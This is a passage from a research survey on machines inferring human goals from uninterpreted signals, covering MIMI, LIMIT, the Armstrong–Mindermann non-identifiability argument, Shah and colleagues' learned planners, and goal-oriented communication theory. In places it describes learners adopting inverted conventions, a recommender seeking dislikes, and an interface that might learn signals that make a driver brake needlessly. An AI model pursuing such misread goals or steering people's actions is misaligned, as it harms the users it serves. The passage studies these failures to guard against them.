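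The formula also rewards regular commands less than its motivation suggests. Reddy and colleagues derive it by adding two quantities:

[H(x) − H(x | s)] + [H(x | s) − H(x | s, s′)].

The first term measures how well the situation predicts the command, and the second measures how much the command affects what happens next. H(x | s) is the irregularity that an intuitive interface should reduce, but it is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels out. If every key on a keyboard types a different letter, the letter always identifies the key, so a scrambled layout scores as high as a familiar one, provided people press each key equally often on both.

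MIMI still favoured the easier angles in the experiment, possibly for practical reasons. A cursor stuck at the edge of the screen moves the same way after many different commands, which lowers the score of an angle that confuses people. The researchers also estimated the information with a small, briefly trained network, which probably detects regular commands more easily than erratic ones.

Because the person knows the goal, they can see that the cursor is moving away from the target and reverse the mouse, while the interface has no evidence that anything is wrong. This matters most when no convention is obvious from the start. In a further test, Reddy played the landing game by changing the distances between his thumb and his fingers. After 200 games, he and the interface had arrived at gestures that usually avoided a crash and occasionally landed the craft. Reddy was the only player in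 this test, and he had helped design the method.

### When the machine signals to the person

The same problem arises when the machine has the information and the person has to interpret the signals. *LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023) gives the example of someone looking for a lost phone. The interface has the phone's location and can turn on lights, but the lights have no agreed meaning.

Let *h* be the hidden information, here the phone's position, and *a* the person's action in situation *s*. LIMIT tries to maximise

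I(a; h | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, h).

This is high if the person could go in many directions but reliably goes in one of them once the phone's position is fixed. Because the interface can't compute this directly, it trains three neural networks. One predicts how the person will respond to a signal, another chooses the signals, and a third estimates the phone's position from the predicted actions. If the third network's estimates are accurate, different positions must be leading to different actions.

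Christie and Losey describe how this can produce an inverted convention. The interface might show a blue light when the phone is on the right and a red light when it is on the left, while the person goes left for blue and right for red. The score is then as high as possible, because the person's actions depend perfectly on the phone's position, but the person always walks away from the phone. After finding out where the phone was, the person can reverse the meanings. Both conventions score equally well, so the interface is unlikely to keep reversing its signals at the same time as the person. LIMIT also trains mostly on recent data, which helps it follow the person's new behaviour.

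In an online test, 37 people guessed a phone's position from two coloured bars, nine times with LIMIT and nine times with an interface that used a randomly chosen rule to turn the position into colours. After each guess, they saw the right answer. Their guesses were more accurate with LIMIT. However, the researchers had trained LIMIT beforehand on simulated people, and it did not adapt during the test, so only the participants could learn.

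In a second experiment, 11 people did three tasks in person, and both sides could adapt. The participants moved a robot arm according to the pitch of a note, searched a room using two strips of lights, and guided the arm as the pressure changed in air bags wrapped around it. Christie and Losey compared LIMIT with an interface that knew the participants' goal and searched for signals that improved their results.

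LIMIT led to significantly smaller errors than the competing method only with the lights. With the sounds and the air bags, people ended up about equally far from the right position with both methods, but with LIMIT they got there faster and with less unnecessary movement. The statistical tests treated each round as independent although the same 11 people produced all of them, so the differences are less certain than the tests suggest. Each person had only five or ten rounds per task with each interface, which gave the competing method little time to search.

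Participants found out the right position after every round, as in the online test. In real use, someone looking for a phone would eventually find it or give up, but people don't always discover that they have misunderstood a signal. Without feedback on the right position, they would have no more evidence than the interface has for abandoning an inverted convention.

LIMIT can also make people react when they shouldn't. Christie and Losey imagine an interface that tells a driver where nearby pedestrians are. The driver should keep going if someone is walking along the opposite pavement. But LIMIT gets a higher score if the driver's actions depend on the pedestrian's position, so it might learn signals that make the driver brake or accelerate. Christie and Losey suggest combining LIMIT's objective with a reward for the task, which would require someone to tell the interface what the driver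 is trying to do.

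## Are there general limits on separating goals from signals?

If two explanations predict the same data, no learner can tell them apart from that data alone, whether the signals are words, brain activity or coloured lights. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that this limits how reliably a learner can act. Suppose two situations call for different actions but produce exactly the same distribution of observations. A method that relies only on these observations, however many it has, chooses each action with the same probability in both situations. If it is right with probability *q* in one, it is right with probability at most 1 − *q* in the other, so in one of them it fails at least half of the time.

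In the corridor, for example, no method can do better than a coin toss both when the goal is on the left and when it is on the right. To do better, the learner needs a reliable statement from the teacher, an action that makes the two cases produce different signals, or a good reason to rule out one case. The proof doesn't show how common such ties are, but older work on human preferences suggests that some are unavoidable.

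### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what people want from what they do. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long a job will take. A learner that doesn't know these mistakes in advance has to infer both the person's goal and their way of pursuing it.

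Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the goal as a reward function R and the way of pursuing it as a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits a person with policy π if p(R) = π. They give the learner complete knowledge of π, so it can predict what the person would do in every state. Their argument then runs as follows:

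1. Every reward function fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always returns π.
2. The learner might therefore prefer the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can produce. This is a formal version of Occam's razor.
3. Applying *p* to R gives π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself.
4. Some useless pairs are hardly more complex than π. One combines the planner that always returns π with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
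5. Any fitting pair also has a reversed version. Define the planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the program.

Someone who walks to a café every morning may want coffee and be good at getting it, or may want to avoid coffee and be as bad as possible at avoiding it. Both explanations predict the same walk on every morning and in every city.

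A learner that acts on the wrong explanation can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. The learner can't use the person's behaviour to rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour.

To show that simplicity favours the useless pairs, they must also show that the intended pair is clearly more complex. They conjecture that it is and give informal arguments. The intended pair has to specify every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from mistakes.

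These arguments are fairly weak. They show that the intended pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and describing people's goals and biases might be the shortest way to describe what they do. Physics has a similar problem, because a list of everything that has happened also fits the evidence, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

This objection doesn't affect the reversed pair, because step 5 doesn't depend on how complex people are. It only requires a programming language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the useless pairs either, since a planner that always returns π takes about as long to run as π.

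### How far this applies to teachers and signals

The reward function corresponds to the task, and the planner to the teacher's whole way of turning a task into signals. The reversed pair corresponds to reading the signals with their meanings inverted, and the planner that ignores its input corresponds to a teacher who would send the same signals whatever the task. The correspondence can't be exact, because self-calibrating interfaces find the right task in many experiments.

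One difference is that the planner may be any function, whereas an interface fixes most of the planner in advance and leaves only the signals for "correct" and "wrong" unknown. An inverted decoder then fits perfectly only if the list of tasks contains a mirror-image task, and in the T-shaped world that list has none.

The reversed reward for G1, however, means "stay away from G1", which was never on the list. If it had been, the two tasks would have given opposite labels to every action, including moves in the trunk, and no experiment could have separated them. Self-calibration works partly because designers leave out tasks like "avoid this square". Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people want, or how rational they are, that observation alone can't supply.

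Consistency scoring is itself a preference for simple explanations, since it selects the task whose labels a simple decoder can predict. It can succeed where a general preference for simplicity fails because the list of tasks and the rule for judging actions are already fixed.

Interaction-grounded learning has no list of candidate tasks, so the reversed task is always possible. The learner rules it out by assuming that random actions rarely succeed, which is also an assumption about what the teacher wants.

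A cursor can choose informative moves, whereas someone inferring preferences often just watches. This difference matters less than it may seem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already has the person's response to every situation and would gain nothing from further experiments. Their result concerns ties that remain even with all possible data, while the tie in the bar of the T comes only from missing data.

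An interface may also need less than the full reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning a task and whose average loss shrinks towards zero. An observer can in general infer only which action this person prefers in each state, not how the other actions compare. That is enough to copy the person in the same world, but not to choose between the other actions when the preferred one is unavailable.

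### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested what happens when a learner infers the planner and the rewards together. Simulated people walked through 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards, some of them negative. There were 12 kinds of people. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, with or without random slips. A neural network played the part of the planner. The table shows how much reward the learner earned by acting on what it had inferred, as a share of the maximum:

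| What the learner assumed or knew | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| People make random slips | 79.7% |
| The true rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 examples | 89.5% |
| No rewards, but the network first learned to plan well | 86.4% |
| No rewards and an untrained network | 2.6% |

The last learner had only the behaviour to learn from and learned almost nothing useful. A fully reversed reward would probably have given a strongly negative figure, so the network more likely learned some other wrong reward and a planner that turned it into the right behaviour.

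This learner nevertheless predicted the simulated people's moves better. When they planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of their moves in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the learner whose network had first learned to plan well. It also predicted better for the five kinds of biased people who made no random slips. Someone choosing between the two explanations by how well they predicted would therefore have chosen the useless one.

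Both successful remedies add something that behaviour can't supply. One starts with a network that plans well, which amounts to assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The other uses known rewards as a form of calibration. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) takes calibration further by training a model to go directly from behaviour to reward, with no planner in between. With enough data, the method makes the best possible inference, even when the behaviour is clumsy or consists of gestures. This guarantee holds only if people behave in use as they did in training, so it doesn't cover a teacher with a private code.

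Assuming a planner instead is risky if the assumption is slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out how far people can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, it follows that the usual model of random slips leads to the right behaviour only if people take the best action more often than any other. The interfaces have a similar limit, because a teacher who misjudges most actions looks like a careful teacher with the opposite signals. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that even very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

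Economists have the same problem when they estimate preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model built on a wrong assumption can fit people's choices perfectly and still mispredict what they would do in new circumstances. It also describes a case where the goal is known. Professional tennis players want to win the game, so researchers could infer from their serves how they rated their chances with each kind of serve.

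### Finding a language by trying

A second theory is more optimistic because it assumes the learner gets some evidence of success. *Universal Semantic Communication I* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) asks whether two intelligent beings could communicate meaningfully with no common language or background. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) answers this for cases where communication serves a goal, such as getting a document printed.

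In one of their examples, a computer has to print a stream of zeros and ones on an unfamiliar printer. One model prints each bit as it arrives, and another prints the opposite. A computer that knows which model it has can easily use either. But without feedback, no single strategy works for both, because the computer receives the same information in either case. If the computer also receives one readable bit that shows whether the last printout was right, it can send the bits unchanged at first and switch to sending their opposites if the printout is wrong.

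Goldreich and colleagues call this ability sensing. It has to meet two conditions. If the computer is failing, signs of failure must keep appearing, and if it is using a strategy that suits the printer, they must eventually stop. With sensing like this, a computer can use any printer that at least one strategy on its list can operate:

1. Follow the first strategy on the list.
2. Ignore signs of failure for a set period, since earlier mistakes may still be having effects.
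3. If a sign of failure appears after that, go on to the next strategy.
4. If false alarms are possible, keep returning to earlier strategies, for example in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3.

The computer eventually abandons every strategy that fails and stays with one that works. This counts as success because the theory allows a limited number of failures.

That number can be enormous. Suppose a printer ignores every message that doesn't begin with a particular ℓ-bit password. If the password is chosen at random, the computer has at most an m/2^ℓ chance of finding it within *m* attempts. It therefore has at least a one-half chance of still failing after 2^(ℓ−1) attempts, which gives an average of at least 2^(ℓ−2) failures. For 20 bits, that is about 262,000. Goldreich and colleagues prove a smaller lower bound, 2^((ℓ−3)/2), for goals where the outcome of an attempt may stay undecided for a while.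 Both bounds grow exponentially with the length of the password, whatever method the computer uses.

Tasks and decoders are usually easier to find than passwords, because a wrong password rules out only itself, while one signal can be evidence against many explanations at once, as each press was in the example with two buttons. This is why E2G can search so many policies and decoders with relatively little data. Goldreich and colleagues conjecture that some natural kinds of device also allow similar shortcuts.

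### When the only evidence is the unread signal

The learners in the grid experiments can't tell when they have succeeded, because they can't yet recognize the teacher's signal for "correct". They are like a computer that has one of the two printers and gets no feedback about the printout.

Consistency can partly replace sensing, because a contradiction suggests that the current reading is wrong. If the teacher is steady, the true reading shouldn't keep producing more contradictions than noise explains. But this method works only if wrong readings eventually do, and in the corridor they never do. The theory therefore doesn't remove the need for identifiability.

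One of Goldreich and colleagues' examples appears to avoid this limit. A weak computer asks a powerful one to solve mathematical problems, without knowing its language or getting outside feedback. For some kinds of problem, the weak computer can check an answer by asking further questions, because wrong answers will probably conflict with one another. This works because mathematics determines the right answer, whereas nothing outside the teacher determines what the teacher wants.

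A learner can sometimes succeed without sensing if mistakes are harmless. Goldreich and colleagues describe goals that only require the right message to arrive at some point, so the computer can try more and more strategies in each session without finding out which one worked. A cursor in the corridor could similarly visit both ends. This would satisfy a teacher who only wants it to reach the goal, but not one who wants it to stop there.

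### Could a learner notice that its reading is wrong?

Whether a learner can discover that it has misread the signals depends on why it misread them. If it had too little data, more signals will usually reveal the mistake, as long as it keeps comparing rival explanations and updating its decoder. But if two explanations are exact mirror images, acting on the wrong one produces no unexpected signals. If the learner stops the cursor at the wrong end of the corridor, the teacher sends the signal for "wrong", which the learner's inverted decoder reads as "correct".

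A stop in the middle could still reveal the mistake. Suppose the learner favours the inverted reading by 9 to 1, and each such stop produces a signal that points to the true reading 80% of the time. Each signal that points to the true reading multiplies its odds by four, and each one that points to the inverted reading divides them by four. Once signals for the true reading outnumber the others by five, which takes eight or nine stops on average, the odds are about 114 to 1 in its favour. But a learner that is sure of its goal has no reason to stop in the middle, so the designer has to schedule occasional stops as tests.

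Xie and colleagues describe a check for E2G that needs no special actions. On E2G's objective, an inverted solution cannot score above the share of random actions that succeed. A higher score, after allowing for sampling error, shows that the learner's solution is not inverted.

A low score is inconclusive, because the task may simply be hard. A high score can mislead if the designer is wrong about how often random actions succeed. If half of the answers would satisfy the teacher, an inverted solution can score 0.5. A designer who believed that only one answer in ten was right would take that score as proof that the solution was correct. The check therefore protects against unlucky data, but not against a false belief about how many answers the teacher accepts.

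Someone outside the learner may notice a problem first. When the two-state image recommender began to seek dislikes, its developers could see the problem because they knew what the dislike button meant. A teacher may also complain, switch the machine off or take over the controls. These reactions help only if the learner can interpret them without relying on the interpretation that is in doubt. An off switch meets this condition because it works even when the learner has misunderstood everything else.

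The table lists the main methods and what each relies on to exclude an inverted reading:

| Method | What it assumes | How this excludes the inverted reading | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency scoring | The task is on the list, meanings are steady, and no two tasks are mirror images | Swapped meanings lead to contradictions | The learner confidently carries out the wrong task |
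| EEG power ratio | Errors produce stronger signals | Swapping the labels inverts the ratio | The ratio favours the inverted reading |
| Label proportions | The designer knows how often each meaning occurs, and responses to it don't change | Swapped meanings would occur with the wrong frequency | The estimated responses are wrong and may be swapped |
| E2G | Feedback depends only on the reward, and random actions do badly on a task the learner can do well | The inverted solution scores lower | The learner avoids what the teacher wants |
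| AI-IGL | Every single answer is wrong in most contexts | The average decoded reward must be below one half | The learner gives a common answer only where it is wrong |
| Predicting the action from the reaction | Reactions depend on the action only through satisfaction, which is rare, and one reaction is known to be negative | A success makes the action much easier to guess, and the known reaction identifies dislikes | The learner may seek dislikes |
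| Unknown gestures with a known reward | The reward is right | The reward shows which action each gesture stands for | The gestures acquire swapped meanings |
| Borrowed decoder or language model | The earlier reading is better than chance for this person | Most signals count against the inverted reading | More data can strengthen the mistake |
| Learned planner (Shah and colleagues) | People plan fairly well, or some rewards are known | The learner starts close to the right explanation | The inferred reward may be useless even if it predicts behaviour |
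| Rewarding informative commands | People give regular commands to an interface that suits them | It doesn't, so the person has to adapt | A worse interface may score higher |
| Trying strategies in turn (Goldreich and colleagues) | The learner can sense failure | The inverted strategy visibly fails | The learner may keep a strategy that fails |
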